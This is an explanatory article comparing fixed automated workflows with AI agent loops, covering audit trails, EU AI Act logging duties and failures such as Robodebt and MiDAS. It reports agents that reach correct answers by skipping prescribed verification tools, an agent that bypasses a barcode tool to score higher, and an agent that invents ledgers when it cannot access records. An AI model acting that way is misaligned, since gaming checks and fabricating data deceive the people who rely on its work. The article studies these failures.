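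An auditor can explain the fixed workflow's route without such an experiment. If an application escalated at decision 2, the cause was at least one sanctions hit, because the code can't escalate there for any other reason. The workflow's reading step is as opaque as any other model call, but the auditor can still check the extracted names against the share register.

### The whole procedure or one step at a time

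*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured how often agents reach a right answer without doing the work that should support it, and tested whether tighter control of the steps prevents this. It drew its tasks from *SOP-Bench* (2025), a collection of more than 2,000 in which an agent must follow a standard operating procedure, the written instructions for a routine job such as classifying dangerous goods. Experts wrote the procedures, AI generated the tools and data, and people checked the results. The tools are simulations that return prepared outputs.

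Schabert and Peters rewrote each procedure to name the exact tool for every step, state the decision thresholds and cover the exceptions. They used words such as MUST and MAY to mark what was compulsory. They then gave the procedures to the model in two ways. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure, and the model worked through it freely. In the other, a server gave the model one instruction at a time, releasing the next only after the model had reported on the current one.

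All four models have openly available weights. Ministral 3 8B is small, while DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 are much larger. The study has 15,475 trials on 13 procedures, with one trial per task for each model and condition. Most results cover 12 procedures, because the thirteenth branches too widely for the adherence measure to work.

That measure compares two sets of tool names. If *N* is the set of tools that a task calls for and *C* is the set that the model called, then

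coverage = |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

A trial counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the number of correct answers from adherent trials divided by the total number of trials. A correct answer from any other trial is ungrounded, because the model reached it without carrying out enough of the procedure meant to justify it. The payments firm's check calls for four tools, so a correct approval after only a registry lookup would have a coverage of 1/4 and be ungrounded. A correct approval after a registry lookup and a document reading would have a coverage of 2/4 and count as grounded, even though nobody had screened the company.

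Ungrounded answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model, when the whole procedure was in the prompt, and 0.2% to 0.3% with single steps. But shortcuts were common on one procedure, a check on business customers much like the payments firm's. Each model handled 90 cases of it in each condition. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, including 34 of Kimi's 71. With single steps, only Ministral gave any ungrounded answers, 3 of its 39 correct ones. Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that the models produced these answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools, but their measure shows only that the models called fewer than half of them.

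When the four models had to take single steps on this procedure, their combined correct answers also fell from 259 out of 360 (72%) to 178 (49%), while grounded ones rose from 147 to 175. One possible reason is that the case data revealed answers that the prescribed steps did not reliably produce.

Something similar happened in a warehouse inspection that Schabert and Peters excluded from the main study. Its simulated barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it took one step at a time and followed the tool. It scored 57% with the whole procedure in the prompt, because it read the barcode result from a column in the input instead of using the tool. Anyone comparing only the scores would have chosen the agent that bypassed the inspection.

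More explicit instructions can also make shortcuts easier. In a preliminary comparison, DeepSeek solved 61% of tasks with the original procedures in the prompt and 83% with the rewritten ones, but the ungrounded share of its correct answers rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters attribute this rise to the model inferring answers from the rewritten text without calling the tools.

### What the single steps gained and cost

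The table compares results with the whole procedure in the prompt (before each arrow) and with single steps (after it). Path consistency is the share of adherent trials that follow the most common sequence of tools for their procedure. Ordinary accuracy counts all correct answers, whether or not they are grounded.

| Model | Adherent trials | Path consistency | Grounded accuracy | Change in ordinary accuracy | Cost per trial |
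|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

Adherence rose significantly for every model. Only Ministral's grounded accuracy clearly improved, and about two thirds of its gain came from cases it had previously got right by a shortcut. The three larger models each had a statistically significant loss in ordinary accuracy.

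The gain in path consistency was significant only for DeepSeek and GLM. On linear procedures, the larger models came close to following a single path. For example, GLM went from six paths to one when classifying dangerous goods. Ministral's trials followed more distinct paths with single steps than without them. Each task ran only once per condition, so path consistency compares different cases under the same procedure and doesn't show whether the same case would take the same path twice. A low score can be legitimate if different cases belong on different branches.

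Branching procedures also brought the largest losses. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on one version of a referral-fraud check. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead to later steps. Their server did not use tool results to choose the next step, which they leave to future work. The payments firm's workflow does choose its next step in code, so it might avoid some of these losses. The largest gain, 39.8 points, came on a procedure for detecting fake web traffic, which the models had followed poorly when the prompt contained all of it.

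Single steps cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the system resent the conversation so far to the model at every step. The researchers expect prompt caching, which stores the repeated text, to cut much of the extra cost.

The design accounts for part of the fall in ungrounded answers, since a model has to report on every step to reach the end. The measure of adherence is also lenient, because it ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and whether the model used the results. The rise in adherence holds for any threshold from 30% to 70%, but when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence fell with single steps, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They could not resolve this with a stricter measure, because the benchmark does not list the tools that each task needs. Ministral was the only model for which the fall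 in ungrounded answers held under every definition they tried.

The simulated tools never time out or change their format, so the study does not show how well either condition would work with real services. The comparison may also favour single steps, because the researchers used the step records from pilot runs on the same tasks to find and correct faults in the procedures, but did not do the same with the other condition's records. In one customer-service procedure, the records showed that a 14-point deficit came from two steps that checked for escalation before checking whether the problem was solved. An AI agent reordered the checks within a minute, and the deficit shrank to 4 points. With only a wrong final answer, someone would have had to read hundreds of conversations to find the fault.

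However, the model writes the step reports, and the server goes to the next step when it receives one. A report that a screening took place therefore doesn't prove that it did. Schabert and Peters calculated adherence from a separate record of the tool calls, and an auditor would need that record too.

### What a usable trail contains

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, reports that most current logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. For the check on a new business customer, a usable trail would contain at least the following.

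| Part of the trail | What the firm keeps | What an auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application and every document, as received | Whether the model misread the share register |
| Versions | The code, instructions, tool definitions, model and sanctions list in use | Which procedure applied on that day |
| Tool results | Every call with its arguments, reply, time and any error | Whether a screening ran, on which names, and whether it succeeded |
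| Authority | The permissions the system had, who approved the account, and which documents that person opened | Whether the approver had the right to decide and had looked at the evidence |
| Decision | The verdict, the rule or reply that produced it, and any messages to the applicant | Whether the outcome agrees with the evidence |

The software around the model should write the audit trail, and the agent should have no tool that can alter it. Identifiers make the trail's parts easier to connect. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers from appliedAI Institute, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each run of the process that builds a model. If the trail includes every model reply and tool result, a programmer can replay the agent's run.

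A firm can store less data for a fixed workflow than for an open agent loop and still give an auditor the same assurance. The auditor can work out which steps of the workflow ran, and why, from the inputs, the code version and the replies of the model and tools. In an open loop, the model chooses each call based on the whole history, so the firm has to keep all of it. Either trail may contain personal data, such as passports and home addresses, which the firm has to protect.

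### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market and by the organisation that uses it. Article 12 does not distinguish between fixed workflows and agent loops, and it does not require a model's explanation.

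It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the general wording and still lack some of the information the payments firm's auditor would want.

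Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial-services law must keep these logs with the documents that law already requires. Other sectors, such as drug manufacturing, have their own record-keeping rules.

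None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

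These duties may not apply to the payments firm's check. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, while the firm checks companies for sanctions and signs of money laundering. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that anti-money-laundering systems are often outside the creditworthiness category, according to DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the duties could apply if the firm used the same risk score to decide whether to lend to a sole trader.

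A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for this exception. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request.

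## How fixed automation fails silently on unanticipated cases

An auditor can confirm that a fixed workflow completed every step, but the steps may not suit the case. The workflow may then fail silently, as it did with the company that an outsider controlled by contract.

### A company that came back

Suppose Okafor Trading Ltd was founded in 2012 and stopped filing accounts, so the registrar dissolved it in 2022. Last month a new owner had it restored to the register, which many countries allow, and now wants an account with the payments firm. The firm's policy is that a person should review any business with less than two years of continuous trading. The risk score is meant to implement this policy by adding 30 points for a young company.

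The registry lookup converts the register's status into a yes or no. Its programmer knew of two bad statuses, "dissolved" and "in liquidation", and treated every other status as active. The register describes Okafor Trading as "restored", so the company passes decision 1. The sanctions screening finds nothing. The language model reads the new share register correctly, and the names match the application. The risk score calculates the company's age from its founding date, gets 14 years and adds no points. The total is 45, below the threshold of 70, so the code approves the account. With the 30 points, the score would have been 75, and a reviewer would have seen the file.

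Every step in the log succeeded, and the run took the same path as any ordinary approval. A second run would produce the same result because the error is in the code.

### Where the wrong answer comes from

The status rule has a default branch for any value that nobody listed, and that branch lets the application continue. If the programmer had accepted only "active", the unfamiliar status would have sent the application to a reviewer. The workflow also has no branch for a gap in a company's filings.

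A category list causes similar trouble when it forces every input into a known class. If the firm uses a model to sort applicants into companies, partnerships and charities, and the code accepts only those three labels, the model has to give a family trust one of them. The label is valid, so the next step accepts it and applies the wrong check.

A field can keep its format while its meaning changes. The founding date marks the start of a continuous history for most companies, but not for Okafor Trading. A supplier can also change what a field means for everyone at once. If the company that calculates the risk score switched from a 0 to 100 scale to a 0 to 1 scale, the code would still receive a number, but no applicant would reach 70.

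Tests may miss such faults because the assumption that causes them holds in every test case. If, for example, one applicant in 10,000 is a restored company, a random sample of 200 old applications has only a 2% chance of including one.

A designer could add a branch for restored companies, but they may be only one of hundreds of unusual cases. If there are 500 kinds of unusual applicant, each making up one application in 10,000, together they account for 5% of applications. The sample of 200 would contain about ten unusual applicants, mostly of different kinds. Adding a branch for each of those kinds would reduce the uncovered share only from 5% to 4.9%.

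These many rare cases are the best argument for letting a model direct the work. A model that reads the register entry may interpret "restored" correctly and look up the filing history, even though nobody listed that case in advance. But it may not, and agents also fail silently in other ways, such as by giving ungrounded answers.

### Expert systems and screen scripts

Programmers met this problem decades before language models. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two main limits on building large software: the manpower required, and its brittleness on problems "not foreseen by its builders". As an example, they cited the recent history of expert systems, which apply specialist knowledge, often written as if-then rules, to a narrow job. They proposed giving programs common sense. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd knew they "had little chance of success" when they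 started writing that knowledge down by hand in 1984.

Lenat and his co-authors were introducing their own project, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) were more favourable in *Expert Systems*, writing that such systems often succeed because of their narrow focus, and that it is more productive to ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks. This defence works only if someone keeps other tasks away from the program.

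Even a narrow task changes. XCON, originally called R1, worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from DEC. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Wright and colleagues (1993) said the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

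XCON was costly to maintain, but it is not an example of silent failure. Soloway and colleagues described its performance as satisfactory, even though the system was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language for its successor. A company with less money or patience might not have kept the rules up to date with its products.

Robotic process automation (RPA) brought a similar burden to ordinary offices. An RPA script operates other programs by clicking and typing on their screens, which is useful when an old program can't be automated any other way. The script depends on the layout of software that its author may not control. If a script uses six programs and each changes its screens four times a year, its owner needs to check 24 times a year that the script still works.

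Many of these breakages are easy to notice. If an update removes a button, the script can't find it and stops. But suppose the payments firm's script copies dates into an old accounts program, and an update swaps the fields for "date founded" and "date of last check". A script that finds fields by their position will put each date in the wrong place, and the program will accept both. An agent that reads the labels might cope with the swap, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that even cosmetic changes to a desktop made one agent less reliable.

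### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

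The 93% covers only the cases that the state reviewed. The total number of people wrongly accused is at least 20,000 according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), and about 40,000 according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), which also reports a $20 million settlement. Open Minds also reports a 92% error rate from the state auditor, based on appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate across all findings, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

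The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS was programmed to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. Two records can conflict because an employer entered the wrong week or a claimant misread a question. The agency's fraud penalties concern intentional misrepresentation, which a mismatch between records does not establish.

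People noticed the errors, but the agency was slow to act on them. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It began growing in June 2013, before MiDAS was running, so MiDAS doesn't account for all of it. The number of appeals also understated the problem, because the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time, as Open Minds reports. The agency has since replaced the system, according to Michigan Advance.

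### Robodebt

Australia's government used an automated system known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid. A recipient's entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the system used tax records that covered longer periods. The system divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

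Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wages per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Wages assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Although the annual total is right, averaging it makes it look as if the person hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. Averaging is correct for someone who earns the same wage all year, so a test on people with steady jobs would have shown no errors.

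The system did have a route for exceptions, because it prompted people to explain a mismatch. According to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023), if a person did not respond, the system treated their declared income as incorrect and raised a debt. This default also applied to people who could not reply. Some people did supply payslips, bank statements and other information, and the government calculated their debts from those instead.

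Approving a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, and the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

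### Unforeseen cases, unlawful rules and missing reviewers

Both systems got ordinary cases wrong, so neither of these scandals, which critics of rigid automation often cite, is a clean example of failure on a case that nobody could foresee. Justice Murphy wrote that it "should have been obvious" to senior officials and ministers that many recipients do not earn a stable income. The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". In Michigan, the 93% error rate among the findings that the state reviewed is too high to blame on a few strange cases.

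The Australian policy was also unlawful. Under the court's declarations, a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant wage. A debt could therefore be the correct amount and still be invalid. In its overview of the inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), Australia's financial regulator, APRA, similarly distinguishes inaccurate results from breaches of the income rules in the Social Security Act. Instructing an open agent loop to average incomes would have broken the same law.

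Removing human review is a separate cause. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. Even with the same software, a reviewer who had to see payslips before approving a debt could have stopped many of the false ones. In Michigan, the agency did not say until the autumn of 2015 that employees would start to double-check MiDAS's findings. Employers can also remove reviewers from an agent's work, but they may be more confident doing so with a system that behaves predictably in tests.

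The fixed rules themselves also contributed to the failure. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The commission called the automation "extremely rigid" because it would stay the same until a person changed the rules. A clerk who makes a bad assumption about income might drop it after a few angry telephone calls, but Robodebt's software applied its bad assumption to everyone whose case it processed. These cases are strong evidence that fixed automation can repeat one mistake on a vast scale, but much weaker evidence about how often it meets a case that no careful designer would have expected.

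### What a workflow can do about it

Defenders of fixed workflows can reply that the payments firm simply built a poor one. A workflow can have a reject option, a rule by which it declines to decide and passes the case to a person. It can also check invariants, conditions that should hold for every valid case. The firm could add four lines at suitable points in its code:

```
if record.status not in KNOWN_STATUSES:      return ESCALATE
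if record.longest_filing_gap > 18 months:    return ESCALATE
if score < 0 or score > 100:                 return ESCALATE
if random_number() < 0.02:                   return ESCALATE
```

If the list of known statuses leaves out "restored", the first line sends Okafor Trading to a reviewer. The second line would send it there even if the register described the company as active. The third rejects an impossible risk score. The last sends a person a random 2% of the applications that reach it.

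Errors in fixed code are also easier to correct once somebody finds them. The programmer can trace the approval of Okafor Trading to the lines that treat its status as active and its founding date as the start of continuous trading. The firm can then search its records for every other restored company it approved, correct the code and rerun the old applications with the model's stored replies. An open agent loop may have reviewed some restored companies properly and others not, so the firm would have to examine each trajectory.

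Australia's refunds give this argument some support. The court could describe the invalid decisions in a short list of conditions, and by the time of the settlement the government had already repaid A$707.9 million of the A$751 million. But identifying the debts still took "a huge Commonwealth program", according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Being able to trace an error also doesn't help until somebody acts on it. Tribunals had rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

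Outsiders can look for errors too if the rules are public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government bodies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. An expert could find the flaw in income averaging from a one-sentence description, without seeing any cases. Publishing an agent's instructions would reveal less, because they don't determine what the agent does.

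### Why the checks also need foresight

The four added lines require different amounts of foresight. The status check requires the least, since it stops any status word the programmer didn't anticipate. But it does nothing if the register lists restored companies under the familiar word "active". The filing-gap check would then catch Okafor Trading, but a programmer would write it only after realising that a company can have such a gap, which is the same insight needed to write the missing branch.

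The range check would miss the change in the risk score's scale, because every number from 0 to 1 also lies between 0 and 100. The firm could catch that change by monitoring its totals. If 10% of applicants normally score 70 or more, and one day none of 300 applicants does, there is almost certainly a fault, even if nobody had imagined the cause. Totals are much less useful for rare cases, because one restored company among 10,000 applicants would not noticeably change any percentage.

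Some systems detect unusual inputs with statistics instead of a written list, but they still compare only the data that someone chose to collect. Okafor Trading's age, owners and address may all look ordinary, and if the workflow never retrieves the company's filing history, no detector can find the gap in that history.

Random sampling depends less on foresight, because a reviewer may notice something that nobody listed. Suppose that the workflow wrongly approves 20 of 10,000 accounts in a year and reviewers examine 2% of the approvals. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the 20 is

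1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

So a year of reviews has a two-in-three chance of including none of the errors. Even if reviewers saw an error, they would be unlikely to recognise it if their screen showed only the fields that the workflow used.

Sending more cases to people also creates a queue. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later audit of Michigan's agency found about 800,000 fraud investigations still open in December 2022, and that the agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. The audit covered the pandemic, when claims surged, so it does not show how long the queue would be in normal times. But claimants whose cases a workflow sets aside for review may still go without money while they wait.

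An exception route can also fail even when someone foresaw the need for it. Robodebt had "vulnerability indicators", marks on recipients' files that were supposed to exclude some of them from the scheme or get them more help. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, staff applied the indicators inconsistently and they often lapsed, which left vulnerable people subject to the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency write its exclusion criteria into the system's technical specification where possible. It also recommended that the indicators stop expiring automatically, so that staff would have to contact a person before removing one.

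## Experiments comparing fixed and model-directed execution

An open agent loop might handle some unusual cases that a fixed workflow gets wrong or has to send to a person, because the model can change its plan after every result. For example, it can retry a registry lookup that times out, or ask the applicant for a missing page of the share register.

An agent can recover in this way only if a sign of the problem appears in something it reads, the model identifies that sign, and one of the tools can resolve the problem. If each condition holds in 80% of unusual cases, independently of the others, the agent handles only about half of those cases correctly (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

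Such an agent could still make more errors overall than the workflow, because most cases are ordinary. Suppose that a share *u* of cases is unusual. The agent is *g* percentage points less accurate than the workflow on ordinary cases and *h* points more accurate on unusual ones. If all errors matter equally, the agent makes fewer of them when

*u* × *h* > (1 − *u*) × *g*, which means *u* > *g* / (*g* + *h*)

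If *g* is 2 and *h* is 50, unusual cases must make up more than 3.8% of the total. Experiments on stable tasks can estimate *g*, but estimating *h* requires experiments with unforeseen cases.

### Scripts and agents on stable tasks

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script with an agent on a routine clinical task, downloading mammography and breast-ultrasound reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. A programmer had specified every action of the script, while the agent used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to choose its actions based on the content of each page. Both systems processed the same patients twice, a week apart. For each exam on the site, they had to decide whether to download the report, for a total of 456 decisions over the two rounds.

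| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent was also less consistent. The reported percentages imply that it made 12 errors in the first round, including all five missed reports, and 4 in the second. The script made 2 errors in one round and 3 in the other, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the agent's first round. Schulz and colleagues leave the agent's variation for future work to explain. They also say that both systems downloaded every expected report for every registered patient, which contradicts the five misses.

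The script's five errors were silent failures. Some pages contained several frames (separate documents within one page), and the script selected the largest, which was not always the report. Sometimes it read a frame that was still loading. The researchers found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule, and the errors did not recur in later tests.

The website's layout did not change during the study, so the results give an estimate of *g* (2.4 points) but not of *h*. The estimate of *g* depends on one small model. The agent also had limited freedom, because it used the script's rules for selecting exams by date and keyword, and a fixed tool saved each report.

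Scripts also did better on two stable tasks in an earlier comparison, *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025), which ran a script and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 ten times on each task. The script never failed. The agent succeeded nine times at watching a share price, taking about twice as long as the script, and six times at copying details from invoices, taking about ten times as long. It sometimes opened an office program it did not need, and those runs usually failed. With so few runs, neither difference in success was statistically significant.

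The agent was much quicker to set up. Writing its instructions took about 10 minutes for the share price task and 15 for the invoice task, while writing the scripts took 38 and 240. The 240 minutes included learning text-recognition software and an hour correcting a developer's mistake. The researchers timed each job only once. Because it is quicker to set up, an agent could still be the better choice for tasks too rare to justify writing a script.

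### Compiling a written procedure into steps

Replacing a script with an agent changes both what chooses the order of the steps and what carries them out. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) moved the control flow into code but kept agents to carry out the steps.

Their system, ARTIC, turns a procedure written in ordinary language into a program. In one example, a medical procedure assigns patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or recently needed acute care. An agent with the whole procedure may misread "or" as "and", or rely on the doctor's request for a different programme. ARTIC rebuilds such a procedure as follows:

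1. A language model drafts a list of steps. Each step declares which named results it reads and which it produces, and written conditions determine which step comes next.
2. A program looks for steps that contain too many branches or require too much text, and the model splits them. In the example, one step calculates the risk score. The next decides on complex care from that score and the patient's recent treatment, without access to the doctor's request.
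3. A further program checks that every result a step reads is available on every path leading to it.
4. A language model works through invented cases with both the original procedure and the new steps. If the outcomes differ, ARTIC revises the draft.

The finished program is a fixed workflow. The comparison of invented cases relies on a model's judgement, so it does not prove that the program matches the procedure. The comparison does seem to help, because leaving out the correctness checks lowered performance by 16 points.

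Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 procedures, ten from SOP-Bench and one from a healthcare simulator. They compared it with an agent given the original text, an agent given a clearer rewritten version, and a Python program written by a coding agent. The table shows the average percentage of cases resolved.

| Model carrying out the work | Original text | Rewritten text | Python program | ARTIC |
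|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 66 | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 76 | 72 | 85 |

Averaged over the three models, ARTIC's resolution rate was 28 points higher than that of the agent with the original text. Clearer wording could explain much of the gain for Qwen, but little or none of it for the other two. Schabert and Peters found that step-by-step delivery lowered ordinary accuracy for three of four models. But their server did not use results to choose the next step, and their baseline already had rewritten procedures.

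The researchers also ran the healthcare procedure ten times on each of its 25 cases. ARTIC's program succeeded in all ten runs on about 72% of the cases, compared with 16% for the agent with the original text. Single-run success rates were about 88% for ARTIC and 51% for the agent, so requiring every run to succeed lowered ARTIC's rate much less. The ten-run test did not include the rewritten text, which had raised GLM's single-run success on this procedure from 48% to 72%.

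Another test interrupted the work with temporary failures of the model service and forced compression of the agent's history. ARTIC's program still solved every case that both systems had previously solved, while the agent's success rate on those cases fell to 80% under the strongest disturbance. These disturbances affect the software around the model, and do not include applicants or patients whom the procedure's author failed to foresee.

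Compilation took a median of less than five minutes on the SOP-Bench procedures and cost less than $3 on average. If this holds for real procedures, it weakens the argument that agents are cheaper to set up.

### Where the open loop won

The open loop also did much better on the healthcare procedure. The agent with the original text resolved 36% to 48% of the cases, while the Python program resolved 8% to 12%. According to Xu and colleagues, the Python programs often used shortcuts such as keyword matching, which can work for simple rules but may not suit complex procedures. On ten of the 11 procedures, the Python program's score was the same whichever model it called, which suggests the model had little influence on its answers.

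ARTIC used a fixed order of steps and resolved 76% to 88% of the same healthcare cases. So the Python program's poor result is better evidence against replacing judgement with crude rules than against fixed control flow.

An agent given the original text also beat ARTIC on warehouse inspection with all three models. Qwen resolved 80% of those cases from the text and 50% with ARTIC. Schabert and Peters had found that an agent could score higher on this task by bypassing the simulated barcode tool, so the result may not be evidence of useful flexibility. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the generally low scores on this procedure to cases that need a model's judgement.

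They give the same explanation for the check on business customers, where ARTIC resolved 62% to 64% of cases. In this procedure, the reviewer must decide whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website is a typo or a sign of invented details. Code can ensure that the model is asked this question, but the model still has to answer it.

### Vague and specific instructions

In a master's dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) varied only the instructions given to a GPT-4o agent. The agent attempted 12 office tasks, such as comparing a trust's beneficiaries in two sets of records. The vague version of each task mainly described the desired result. The specific version also set out details such as the files to read, the method and the output format.

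With specific instructions, the agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints (conditions that a program could verify) and completed four tasks, compared with 24 checkpoints and two tasks with vague instructions. Both conditions used the same open loop, so the experiment tested prompting rather than fixed control flow. The specific instructions also directed the agent to local copies of the files, which helped it avoid login problems. On the tasks that depended most on messages and calendars, the agent passed about 35% of checkpoints with either set of instructions.

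When the agent couldn't open the real records, it sometimes invented ledgers or balances and continued, more often when its instructions were vague. The ability to change the plan after a failed step should help an agent in unusual cases, but here it concealed a fault that would otherwise have been visible.

### Changing the interface or the input

*Plover* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots does not need the fixed positions or hidden identifiers that make scripts brittle. Průcha and colleagues included one task with a changing interface, a web form whose fields move after every round. The script completed all ten runs. The agent consistently found the moved fields but failed its only run because its software froze. Průcha and colleagues concluded that agents adapt more flexibly to dynamic interfaces, and Schulz and colleagues cite them for this, but the evidence on moving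 fields is one unfinished run. The task also provides little evidence about unforeseen changes, because the script's developer knew that the fields would move.

Other experiments changed the conditions for agents without comparing them to scripts. In *D-GARA* (2025), interruptions reduced agents' success by more than 17.5% on average, though larger models handled them better. *RealGUINoise* (2026) found that disturbances to the interface lowered task completion for every agent tested. Some agents that scored the same on a clean interface scored very differently on a disturbed one, so success under stable conditions did not reliably predict robustness. Disturbances also made agents less safe, and one agent's safety score fell from 100% to 54.3%. An unexpected window would often stop a script with a visible error, while an agent may continue and take a risky action.

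Training can make a model more accurate without making it much less sensitive to changed inputs. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), typos reduced a small model's accuracy at calling tools from 63.7% to 59.1%. Training on varied interfaces raised its accuracy to 74.9% without typos and 70.5% with them, so the drop was almost as large as before.

*A Decade in a Day* (2026) uses past releases of desktop programs as a more natural source of change, varying only the release while keeping the agent, tasks and grading the same. Running a script written for an early release on later ones would show how often ordinary updates break it, and whether an agent would still have completed the tasks.

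### Recovery with and without preparation

In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes. They gave a GPT-4o web agent 15 tasks, such as finding concert tickets, and variations of those tasks with different details, categories or websites. Some versions of the agent had a workflow with checks before and after important actions. If a check failed, the agent could retry the step up to three times.

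| Help given to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Task description only | 24.2% |
| Record of an earlier successful run | 41.4% |
| General plan | 48.6% |
| Workflow with checks, but no prepared fixes | 50.1% |
| Workflow with checks and prepared fixes | 70.1% |

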